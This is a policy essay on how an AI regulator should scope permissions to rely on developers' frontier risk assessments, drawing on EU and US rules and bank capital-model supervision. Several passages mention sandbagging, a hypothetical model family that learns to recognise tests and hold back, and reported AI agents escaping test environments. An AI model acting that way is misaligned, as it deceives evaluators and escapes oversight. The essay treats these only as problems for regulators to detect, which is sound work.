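# Choosing the unit of permission for AI developers' self-assessment of risk

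## What it means for a regulator to rely on a developer's risk assessment

A frontier AI risk assessment is a developer's documented judgement of how much harm one of its most capable models could cause and whether the safeguards around that model are sufficient. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write these assessments. A regulator that receives one can treat it only as information, or it can let the assessment count towards the developer's legal duties, so that the developer avoids a stricter requirement.

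A permission is a formal, revocable decision by a regulator to let a developer's own risk assessment count towards its legal duties. Without one, the developer must meet the default obligation, which might be testing by a government laboratory or a fixed list of safeguards that applies whatever the tests show. The regulator must decide how much each permission covers. A permission could cover one model, a model family (models that share a base model or training lineage), one risk domain (such as biological weapons or cyberattack), or one assessment method (a defined procedure for testing a model and drawing a conclusion from the scores). The unit of permission is whatever a single permission covers and a single withdrawal removes. Bank supervisors have chosen such units for decades, because they let banks use in-house models to calculate how much capital to hold. No AI regulator appears to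 have had to choose one yet.

### What a risk assessment contains

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary rulebook that independent experts drafted to help developers comply with the AI Act. It sets out the parts of a risk assessment. The developer first lists the ways its model could cause large-scale harm and writes scenarios for each. The developer then tests the model's capabilities, with methods that range from question sets and benchmarks to red-teaming, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

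A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation by giving the model more computing time, better prompts, tools or extra training. The appendix on elicitation in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's text, requires testers, at a minimum, to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and to give the model the tools it will have in real use. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

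The developer then compares the model's scores with thresholds. Under the Code, it defines measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that people find ways around. The developer chooses the tiers itself, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch.

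If a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards (filters, refusal training, access for vetted users only), the developer has to judge whether the safeguards would withstand people trying to break them. Finally, the developer argues in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code also calls for a description of the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. This may be the most useful part of the assessment for a regulator, because the developer has in effect written the grounds for withdrawing a permission.

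Each of these parts depends on the one before it, so an early mistake can carry through to the later ones. Suppose a model's true ability on some test is $c$, weak elicitation hides an amount $e$, the threshold is $T$ and the margin is $m$. The developer concludes that the model is safely below the threshold when $c - e + m < T$. A model at or above the threshold can be misjudged as below it only if $e$ is larger than $m$. For example, with a threshold of 50 and a margin of 10, a model with a true ability of 55 might score only 35. Adding the margin gives 45, so the developer classifies the model as below the threshold. It then never builds the safeguards for the higher tier, and its written argument can be flawless given the measured score.

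### Three arrangements

Developers assess themselves under very different legal conditions, and the differences show up when an assessment turns out to be wrong.

When self-assessment is voluntary, a developer assesses its own risks because nobody else does. CSET summarised reviews of company practice from before the EU duties took effect. The reviews found that almost no company had defined thresholds for acceptable risk, and in one review fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A poor voluntary assessment may do some harm to a developer's reputation, but it breaches no duty to assess.

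Under mandated self-assessment, the law requires the developer to assess its models and report the results. A regulator that doubts them can ask questions, run its own tests, impose a fine or act against the model, but it cannot withdraw approval of the assessment, because it never gave any.

To grant permission, the regulator examines how a developer assesses risk and decides that the result may stand in for the default obligation. If the regulator loses confidence in the assessment, it withdraws the permission and the default obligation applies again. Withdrawal is milder than a recall because the model can stay on the market if the developer meets the default obligation. Withdrawal also need not be a punishment, since a legislature could let the regulator withdraw permission because an assessment is unreliable, without proof of misconduct.

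Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both assumptions are reasons for a regulator to use a developer's risk assessment. The paper also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason for the regulator to be able to stop relying on that assessment. It recommends broad principles under close oversight, not permissions, but its assumptions apply well enough to permissions too.

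### What EU and US rules use, as of December 2026

The EU uses mandated self-assessment. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class currently presumed to include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, to evaluate their models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer following the Code sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these duties, by the time the model goes on the market. The developer then goes ahead based on its own finding that the risk is acceptable.

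Sources disagree somewhat about how much legal protection the Code gives. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity" for developers that follow it, while Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's own objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A presumption that the regulator can rebut would fit both descriptions. Neither description makes the protection a permission, because developers get it by following the Code, and the AI Office makes no decision about a particular developer's assessment that it could later revoke.

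The Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that year, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties on general-purpose models already apply (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. All of these powers apply to the developer or its model, and none of them ends reliance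 on an assessment.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes the states as filling the gap. Their legislation again mandates self-assessment, often in a light form. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate, was similar. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required a public safety plan and incident reports within 15 days.

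In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the bill's provisions on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting should override stronger state laws. A Senate draft would go further by creating a duty of care and a federal power to stop a release (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A statute could combine that power with permission for a regulator to rely on a developer's assessment, but the power alone does not grant that permission. The new Congress may rewrite all of this, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call the shape of its AI effort "as yet unclear".

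A permission system for AI developers would require legislation. The discussion of units below is reasoning about how to design that system, with evidence from existing law where it helps.

### One developer under four units

Pellworth, an invented developer, has two model families. Family A has a large model, a smaller sibling and an update with better tool use. Family B has a coding model and its smaller sibling. Pellworth makes 20 separate judgements, assessing each of the five models in the four risk domains that the Code always requires: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

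It assesses the weapons domain with expert question sets and manipulation with studies of human participants. For both cyber offence and loss of control, it uses agent tasks, in which the model works through a long problem with tools.

A permission for the large model covers the four judgements about that model and none about the others in its family. A permission for family A covers twelve judgements, plus those about any closely related model Pellworth adds, until a change is large enough to need fresh permission. A permission for cyber offence covers the cyber judgements on all five models, while the other three domains stay under the default obligation. A permission for the agent-task method covers ten judgements, because the method is used in two domains for each of the five models.

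Suppose the regulator finds that Pellworth underestimated the large model's cyber ability, and withdraws the one permission that covers that judgement. How well this works depends on why Pellworth got it wrong. A step limit in the agent tasks may have cut every model off too early, which would make all ten agent-task judgements unreliable. Or the models in family A may have learned in their shared training to recognise tests and hold back, which would make all twelve judgements on that family unreliable.

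| Unit | Permissions Pellworth needs | Judgements removed by the withdrawal | Step limit: faulty judgements left in force / sound ones lost | Test recognition: faulty judgements left in force / sound ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 4 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 0 |
| Model family | 2 | 12 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| Risk domain | 4 | 5 | 5 / 0 | 9 / 2 |
| Assessment method | 3 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 4 |

Each cause was defined to have one unit that fits it exactly. Real faults will be messier, and a regulator has to choose the unit before it knows which kind of fault it will face.

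### Three tests for a unit

The first test of a unit of permission is administrability, meaning how many decisions the unit creates and how hard they are. Staff numbers make this a binding constraint. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, but they warned in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute that the compute threshold could capture hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit alone. Judging 200 models separately in each of four domains would require 800 judgements, or about 22 for each of the 36 people, not counting updates to the models.

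However, a wider unit of permission can reduce the number of decisions a regulator makes and still take more expert time. To approve a method, the regulator has to predict how a procedure will perform on models that do not exist yet, which is much harder than judging whether one finished model passed one set of tests.

A unit has good error tracking if a fault in one member predicts faults in the others. At Pellworth, the step-limit fault is shared by assessments that use the same method, while the test-recognition fault is shared by models in the same family. Permissions by method will catch related faults together if most real faults come from shared test procedures, and permissions by family will do so if most come from shared training. Only evidence can settle which is the case, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the four units.

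Another consideration is ease of gaming, meaning how easily a developer can arrange models, labels or tests to keep a permission without making the assessment more accurate. A developer could call a successor a new family to leave a bad record behind, or move a troublesome test into a different domain. Social media law offers a close parallel. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their own systemic risks. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. She concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The omission does not prove intent, but it shows how much a developer gains when it can draw the boundary of its own assessment. Some of the four boundaries are easier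 to redraw than others.

### Why withdrawal is the hard case

When a regulator grants a permission, a badly sized unit mostly causes delay. The regulator can ask for more evidence or wait, and the default obligation protects the public in the meantime. A regulator withdraws a permission after something has gone wrong, when the models are in use and customers depend on them, and the size of the unit then determines how much has to change at once.

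A simple calculation shows the problem with a wide unit. Say a permission covers $n$ judgements. Withdrawing it costs $c$ for each one, in retesting and disrupted service, whether or not that judgement was sound. Leaving a faulty judgement in force costs $h$ in expected harm. The regulator has found one fault and thinks each of the others shares it with probability $r$. Withdrawal is worth its cost when

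$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n} > \frac{c}{h}.$$

If the harm is five times the cost, the right-hand side is 0.2. When faults are uncorrelated across judgements ($r = 0$), the regulator should withdraw a permission covering four judgements, where the left-hand side is 0.25, but not one covering twelve, where it is 0.08. If $r$ rises to 0.3, the left-hand side for twelve judgements is 0.36, and the regulator should withdraw that permission too. A permission covering many judgements is therefore tolerable when faults are correlated across them. Otherwise the regulator has to leave in place a permission it knows to be partly wrong, and the developer can predict that it will.

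The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the likelihood that one flagship model accounts for most of the cost and the prospect of a court challenge. Both would probably make a regulator more hesitant. The Commission's statements about its existing powers also suggest hesitancy, though only weakly, since they concern recalls and the first months of enforcement. Its spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

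A regulator could grant a wide permission and withdraw only part of it if the law defined the parts. But each part would then be the real unit for withdrawal and would raise the same questions about its boundary. A regulator could also make withdrawal less disruptive by delaying it. The Code has a small example in its rules for models that get lighter treatment because they resemble a "safe reference model". If the reference model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. But a doubtful assessment stays in force during that time.

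Narrow units fail less visibly. The regulator withdraws the large model's permission and the public record shows firm action, but eight of Pellworth's faulty judgements remain in force because they belong to other permissions. The regulator can pursue those one by one, but each needs its own evidence and procedure, and the regulator has to know where to look, which is hard. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A regulator that hears about faults late and incompletely will often find only one of them, and with a narrow unit it will fix only that one.

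## How bank supervisors set the unit of approval

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require more capital from banks with riskier assets. The standard calculation uses fixed risk weights. A plain corporate loan has traditionally had a weight of 100%, so at the basic minimum of 8% a €100 loan needs €8 of capital. A bank with its supervisor's permission can use its own model's estimates instead. If they produce a weight of 49%, the same loan needs only €3.92. The bank's model corresponds to an AI developer's risk assessment, and the standard calculation corresponds to the obligation that applies by default. The bank saves money when its model produces a low weight, and the supervisor cannot check every calculation.

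### Credit risk: exposure classes and rating systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Regulation, sets the unit of approval for models of credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. In its 2013 wording, Article 143(2) requires a bank to get prior permission for each exposure class and for each rating system. An exposure class is a category of borrower or asset, such as companies or households. A rating system is the procedure a bank uses to sort borrowers by how likely they are to default. A bank that rates large companies with one system and small firms with another needs permission for both systems, even if both kinds of borrower fall in the same class. If a bank also estimates how much it would lose after a default, it needs permission for each approach to estimating that loss.

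An exposure class is roughly comparable to a risk domain in AI, and a rating system to an assessment method, so the EU rule combines two of the four candidate units. The regulation also requires a rating system to cover all exposures of the type for which the bank developed it, so the bank cannot apply it only to the loans where it gives a flattering result. A bank needs new permission to make material changes to an approved system.

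Many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), and each model needs constant checking by the bank and oversight by the supervisor.

### Market risk: the trading desk

Market risk is the risk that prices move against a bank's trading positions. Article 363 of the same EU regulation, as first adopted, had supervisors grant permission for market-risk models by risk category, such as equities, foreign exchange or commodities. International standards have since adopted the trading desk as the unit, which reflects how a bank organises its traders.

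The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk* describes the trading desk as the level at which supervisors approve models. The committee is a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards take effect when national authorities adopt them. It defines a trading desk as a group of traders or trading accounts that carries out a well-defined business strategy within a clear risk management structure.

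The bank proposes its trading desks and the supervisor approves them. For each desk, the bank writes a policy document showing that the desk meets the criteria, which include a head trader, a documented strategy, trading limits and regular risk reports. The supervisor treats the definition of the desk as part of the model approval, both at the start and afterwards, and can object that the proposed desks are too broad for a bank of that size. The bank may divide a desk into subdesks without approval, but subdesks have no role in the capital calculation.

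A bank that sets the boundaries of its own trading desks could draw them to pass the tests. The standard therefore assigns each trading account to a single desk and presumes the same for each trader. A bank that wants a trader to work across several desks has to justify this to its supervisor, and it may not do it only to avoid desk requirements, for example to improve its chances in the tests. The bank's purpose is hard to prove, however, because it can nearly always find some business reason for moving a trader.

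The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the tests. The first is backtesting, which compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Each day the model gives two value-at-risk figures, a loss that the desk should exceed on only 1% of days (the 99th percentile) and a smaller loss that it should exceed on 2.5% of days (the 97.5th percentile). A day when the desk loses more than one of these figures is an exception at that percentile. Over a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions at the 99th percentile and about 6 at the 97.5th. A desk with more than 12 at the 99th percentile or more than 30 at the 97.5th must use the standardised calculation instead of its model. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot avoid one by leaving out data.

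The profit-and-loss attribution test looks for things the risk model leaves out. A bank usually values its trades with a detailed front-office model and measures their risk with a simpler one. The test takes the desk's daily profits and losses over 250 days as each model calculates them, and compares the two series in two ways:

- The Spearman correlation measures whether the two models rank the days in the same order, from worst loss to best profit.
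- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic measures the largest gap between the two distributions. A value of 0.12 means that, at some level of profit or loss, the two models differ by 30 days in how many of the 250 days fall at or below it.

A desk is in the red zone, and loses its model, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the KS statistic is above 0.12. It is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the KS statistic is below 0.09. Any other desk is in the amber zone, where it keeps its model but pays a capital surcharge. A desk can regain its model once its attribution result is green and it has met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months.

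The bank must also backtest the combined portfolio of its approved desks, and the consequences are graduated. With four exceptions or fewer, the supervisor applies a multiplier of 1.50 to the model's capital figure. The multiplier rises in steps from five exceptions and reaches 2.00 at ten or more, when the supervisor may instead forbid the model. Individual risk factors, such as one interest rate or one share price, must also pass a separate eligibility test. A factor that fails gets its own capital charge, but the desk keeps its model.

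One desk's permission can also depend on another's, because at least 10% of the bank's market-risk capital requirement has to come from desks that qualify for internal models. The bank checks this every quarter. Suppose only two desks qualify, accounting for 7% and 5% of the requirement. If the second fails its backtest, the first desk's 7% is below the minimum, and that desk loses its model too, although nobody has found anything wrong with it.

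### How much a desk's results can reveal

Consider a desk whose losses exceed the model's 99th-percentile figure on 3% of days instead of 1%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the model is setting that figure about a fifth too low. The desk should expect 250 × 0.03 = 7.5 exceptions a year, three times the proper number but well within the limit. Treating each day as independent, the chance of more than 12 exceptions in a year is

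$$P(X>12)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{250}{k}(0.03)^k(0.97)^{250-k}\approx 0.040.$$

The desk therefore fails in about 4% of years. The second limit hardly helps, because on the same assumption the desk would have around 14 exceptions at the 97.5th percentile, well below the limit of 30.

Applying the same calculation to the bank-wide thresholds shows how lenient the desk limit is:

| True exception rate | Chance a desk breaches its limit (more than 12) | Chance a bank-wide model leaves the green zone (5 or more) | Chance a bank-wide model reaches the red zone (10 or more) |
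|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | about 2 in a million | 11% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 4% | 87% | 22% |
| 5% | 48% | over 99% | 81% |

A desk model has to produce exceptions at about five times the proper rate before it has an even chance of failing. (Real trading losses tend to come in clusters, which would push the first two figures in the desk column up somewhat.)

The number of days is the same in every column, so the difference comes from the limits the rule-makers chose. The desk limit is probably loose because banks have many desks. If a bank had 50 desks with accurate models, and each desk lost permission to use its model at five exceptions, about five desks would lose permission every year by chance. A supervisor with many small units has to tolerate more exceptions in each one or spend its time on false alarms.

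Testing each desk separately can miss a fault that desks share. Suppose ten desks use the same flawed model and each has a true exception rate of 3%. Together they would have about 75 exceptions a year where 25 would be normal, which is far too many to be chance. But if their exceptions are independent, there is roughly a two in three chance that all ten desks would pass their individual tests. The bank-wide test partly makes up for this, though gains on one desk can hide losses on another. An AI regulator that gave each model a separate permission would split its evidence in the same way.

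### The US proposal of March 2026

US rules currently treat the whole bank as the unit for market-risk models. On 19 March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed using the trading desk instead. *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the proposal would revise the models-based approach to market risk and add a standardised approach as a "credible fallback".

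Under the rule described in *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Simpson Thacher, the standardised calculation would become the default, and a bank could use internal models only on desks that have prior approval and pass quarterly tests. A desk that failed backtesting would lose its model immediately. A poor attribution result, however, would have no automatic consequences for the first three years after the rule takes effect, so even a desk in the red zone could keep its model. After that, a red result would disqualify the desk, and an amber one would reduce the desk's capital saving by an amount that depended on how many of the bank's desks were in the amber zone.

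The delay matters to banks that are upgrading models and validating them desk by desk, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). It would also let supervisors see how often sound desks fail the attribution test before any desk loses permission to use its model for failing. In the meantime, some desks would hold less capital based on models that had failed the test.

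Regulators also have to make permission worth applying for. In *FRTB models find salvation in US Basel III proposal*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, bank risk managers said the proposed changes to the attribution test and to the treatment of risk factors that banks cannot model would make internal models viable for US banks. If a permission is too expensive to get or too easy to lose, banks will use the standardised calculation instead, and AI developers might make the same choice.

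The proposal is firmer than the Basel staffing rule about another boundary, the one between a bank's trading book and its banking book, which have different capital rules. At present, the division depends heavily on why the bank says it holds an asset, and Simpson Thacher notes that some banks moved assets out of the trading book during the financial crisis as their market values fell. The proposal would list types of instrument that always belong in the trading book. If moving an asset between the books lowered a bank's total capital requirement, the bank would have to hold extra capital equal to the reduction. It could not reverse the move. Supervisors would not need to judge the bank's motives, because the move would not reduce the capital it had to hold. A comparable AI rule might let a developer reclassify a model as part of a new family but keep the old family's obligations in force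 until the regulator had examined the change.

Banks objected to how much capital the proposal would require for trading. FindKnowDo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal* summarises comments from three industry associations, including the derivatives trade body ISDA. They cited a study with the eight largest US banks, which found that risk-weighted assets for market risk would rise by 89% under the standardised approach and by 30% under a mixture of models and the standardised approach. The associations represent the firms that would have to hold more capital, so the figures deserve some caution. Still, the gap between the two figures indicates how much desk-level permissions are worth to the banks.

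The associations also asked for better recognition of hedging, netting and diversification. Desk-by-desk approval can reduce that recognition further. For example, one desk might hold corporate bonds while another holds contracts that offset the bonds' losses if interest rates rise. If the bond desk fails its backtest, it moves to the standardised calculation while the other desk keeps its internal model. Each calculation then includes only one side of the hedge, so the bank may need more capital for both sides even though its overall exposure has not changed. AI safeguards can also span units. If one system monitors several models for misuse, an assessment of any single model may give the developer too little or too much credit for that system.

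In the United States, the desk remains a proposed unit until the agencies adopt the rule, which is nearly final. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). Bankers and lawyers no longer expect major changes to the text, according to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). In May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, which made it hard for risk teams to get resources to prepare.

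### What happened to German banks' estimates after approval

The best evidence here on whether approval changes the quality of a bank's assessments comes from Germany, where Behn and colleagues studied the switch to model-based credit rules that began in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use internal models, but they made about half of the loans. The supervisor approved models one loan portfolio at a time, in an order agreed with each bank several years ahead. A bank could not choose individual loans to move to the new rules, and it could not move a portfolio back.

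A portfolio could wait years for approval, because the bank had to have used the model internally for at least three years and shown that it did not over- or underpredict defaults. During the wait, the bank still estimated each borrower's probability of default and reported it to the central bank, but the estimate did not affect its capital requirements. The researchers could therefore compare two sets of estimates from the same banks for 2008 to 2012, one in which a low estimate reduced capital requirements and one in which it did not. If the supervisor had approved each bank's models all at once, the second set would not have existed.

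Comparing all approved loans with all waiting loans would be misleading if the borrowers differed. So the researchers looked at firms that borrowed from two banks at once, where one bank's loan was in an approved portfolio and the other's was still waiting. Both banks were estimating the same thing, the chance that the firm would default within a year. In simplified form, their main comparison was

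$$\log(PD_{fbt}) = a_{ft} + b_{bt} + \delta M_{fbt} + \varepsilon_{fbt},$$

where $PD_{fbt}$ is the probability of default that bank $b$ reports for firm $f$ in year $t$, and $M_{fbt}$ is 1 if the loan is in an approved portfolio and 0 if not. The term $a_{ft}$ absorbs everything about the firm in that year and $b_{bt}$ everything about the bank in that year. What remains, $\delta$, is the difference associated with approval. Across the different versions of this regression, estimates for approved loans were 22% to 45% lower.

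The lower estimates were also less accurate. Estimates that counted towards capital were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large error when the average estimate for approved loans was 1.8%. Actual default rates on those loans were between 2.1% and 3.0% in every year of the study. Estimates for waiting loans showed no significant error on average. Banks also charged higher interest on approved loans, about 8.9% against 7.7% on waiting loans, which suggests they knew the approved loans were riskier than their official estimates implied. The interest-rate evidence is less secure because the researchers had to work out the rates indirectly, for a smaller set of loans.

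However, banks started with the portfolios where they were most active and had the most data, so the order of approval was not random. Behn and colleagues argue that this should have made the approved models better than those still awaiting approval, so the true effect of approval may be larger than they measured.

A bank could also have moved some portfolios first because their estimates were low. If ten equally good models each have some random error, the lowest estimates will on average be too low, even if nobody has tampered with them. The order agreed years ahead and the supervisor's accuracy checks make this less likely but don't rule it out. A bank might also have inflated its estimates for portfolios still waiting for approval, to look cautious and win it. The researchers reply that the supervisor checked for overprediction as well as underprediction, and that supervisors reported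 no evidence of the tactic. But their yearly averages show estimates for these portfolios slightly above actual defaults from 2009 onwards, so banks may have been a little cautious.

A further test weakens the case for selection. Under the formula that turns default estimates into capital, lowering an estimate saves more capital when the borrower is safe. Cutting an estimate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the loan's risk weight by about 30 percentage points, while cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers it by only about 8. Banks therefore gained most by understating the risk of their safest borrowers. Among firms with below-median estimates, the underprediction was about 1 percentage point larger for approved loans than for waiting ones, while among other firms there was no significant difference. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for every difference between a bank's approved and waiting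 pools in each year. An incentive to save capital would produce this pattern, but a general difference in quality between the pools would not.

The researchers also compared two versions of the model-based approach. In the simpler one, the bank estimated only the probability of default and the regulator fixed the other inputs. In the advanced one, the bank also estimated how much it would lose. Loss rates were higher under the advanced version in every year, yet risk weights were lower in all but one. Banks that estimated more of the inputs produced risk weights that tracked losses less well.

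Based on this study, I think an AI regulator should expect developers' assessments to become more favourable once the regulator relies on them, and should introduce permissions in stages so that it can see the change. For example, it could give Pellworth, the invented developer with five models, permission for two of them while still requiring it to submit assessments for the other three. The regulator could then test all five models itself and compare the errors in the two sets of assessments.

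### The end of all-or-nothing modelling

Basel II allowed approval by portfolio but expected a bank that modelled some of its lending to extend its models to nearly all of it over time. Otherwise, a bank would model only the portfolios where doing so lowered its capital requirement. Suppose the standardised calculation requires €8 million of capital for each of two portfolios, while the bank's models give €5 million for one and €11 million for the other. Modelling both or neither requires €16 million in total, but modelling only the first requires €13 million.

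The Basel reforms of 2017 dropped this expectation across asset classes. A bank may now model its mortgages and leave its corporate loans on the standardised approach, as long as it does not choose selectively among the mortgages. Other parts of the same reforms probably explain the change. They ended the use of models for shares and restricted it for loans to banks and large companies, where defaults are too rare to estimate well, so banks could no longer model everything. They also set a floor on a bank's total risk-weighted assets, at 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. The floor limits the gain from choosing selectively but does not remove it. In the example, the floor would be €11.6 million, and the bank would keep its whole €3 million saving.

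The old rule also had a drawback, because a bank with excellent mortgage data but poor data on companies had to commit to modelling both or give up on models. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off if a developer could assess cyber risk well but biological risk badly. Requiring permission for every domain would leave the good assessment unused, while letting the developer choose would encourage it to apply only where its own assessment would save it money.

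US regulators' 2026 proposal would remove internal models from credit-risk calculations entirely, unlike the rules in other countries that follow the Basel standards, according to ISDA's *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026). Banks could still use internal models for market risk, with approval given desk by desk.

### Daily results and rare disasters

Bank supervisors can check models against outcomes. A trading desk produces a profit or loss every day, and the German study began with 66,045 lending relationships in 2008, each of which could end in default. The harms that matter most in AI risk assessments are rare and may never have happened. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the true figure is 1%, a year without one is 99.9% likely on the developer's figure and 99% on the true one. Such a year therefore gives almost no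 evidence about which figure is right. Smaller events, such as attempts at misuse or agents exceeding their instructions, happen more often and could serve as partial evidence if developers detect and report them.

The attribution test may be a better model for AI than backtesting, because it compares two calculations and can be run before a disaster happens. A regulator could repeat a sample of a developer's routine tests with much stronger elicitation and measure how far the scores move. Similar scores would not prove the assessment right, since both versions could miss the same ability. Sandbagging could also distort both, which is not a problem with market prices.

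Banks also have an immediate fallback: when a desk loses approval for its model, the bank can apply the standardised calculation to the same positions that day and hold more capital. If an AI developer's fallback were testing by a government laboratory, the tests could take weeks while customers went on using the model. Unless the regulator had arranged interim safeguards before granting permission, it would have to suspend the model or leave it running on an assessment it no longer trusted.

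## How to tell whether a unit captures the errors in an assessment

A regulator that repeats some of a developer's tests with stronger elicitation learns how wrong those assessments were. Under a permission, it trusts the assessments it did not repeat, which makes sense only if assessments in the same unit tend to go wrong together. Suppose an invented developer, Pellworth, holds a permission for its agent-task method. If the regulator checks three of the ten agent-task judgements and leaves the permission in place, it is making an inference about the other seven. How good that inference is depends on how much of their error the ten judgements share.

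### Measuring an error

The error in an assessment is the gap between the developer's conclusion and what a thorough independent check would find. A thorough check has to use stronger elicitation than the developer did. In the earlier example, the model scored 35 but a perfect check would find its true ability of 55, so the error is 20 points. An error is positive when the developer understated the risk.

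Few checks will overturn a developer's conclusion, so a regulator that recorded only reversals would discard most of what it learned. It would learn more by comparing the scores behind the conclusion with those from the check. A biology question set and a study of manipulation produce scores in different units, so the regulator needs a common scale. It could divide each error by the developer's own safety margin. If the margin is 10 points, an error of 20 points equals 2 margins, and any error above 1 is too large for the margin to cover.

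This measure leaves out any ability that the checker also misses, so everything below concerns errors that a better check would reveal.

### Splitting the error into parts

Write the error in one judgement as a sum:

$$e = \mu + D + F + M + K + Q + (\text{interactions}) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average error across all developers. The other parts are departures from that average:

| Part | Judgements that share it | A possible cause |
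|---|---|---|
| $D$, developer | All of one developer's judgements | The safety team gets too little computing time |
| $F$, family | All judgements on one model family | Shared training taught the models to recognise tests |
| $M$, model | All judgements on one model | An update added a skill that the tests do not exercise |
| $K$, domain | All judgements in one risk domain | Experts overlooked a route to harm |
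| $Q$, method | All judgements from one assessment method | A step limit stops agents too early |
| $\varepsilon$, remainder | None | A bug affected a single test run |

An interaction is an error that occurs only when a particular model family is assessed with a particular method. For example, family A's models might recognise agent tasks as tests but behave normally in studies with human participants. A permission for the whole family, or for the whole method, would then cover some sound judgements as well as the faulty ones.

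If the parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the total variance of the errors, and the correlation between the errors in two judgements is the share of that total that comes from the parts they have in common. Suppose the developer part accounts for 0.2 of the variance, the method part for 0.3 and the family part for 0.1. A cyber judgement on a family A model and a loss-of-control judgement on a family B model both use agent tasks, so they share the developer and method parts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A weapons judgement and a manipulation judgement on two models in family A share only the developer and family parts, so their errors have a correlation of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. With these numbers, a method permission groups errors better than a family permission.

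The developer part appears in both sums. Because every permission belongs to one developer whatever the unit, this part raises the correlation inside all four kinds of unit by the same amount, so it is no reason to prefer one kind over another.

A regulator may also be unable to tell which part of a unit is causing the errors. Pellworth assesses weapons only with expert question sets and uses those sets for no other domain. If its weapons judgements all turn out too optimistic, the regulator cannot tell from Pellworth's data whether the domain or the method is at fault. The regulator would have to ask Pellworth to try another method on weapons, or look at a developer that already uses one there.

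### Generalizability theory and the intraclass correlation

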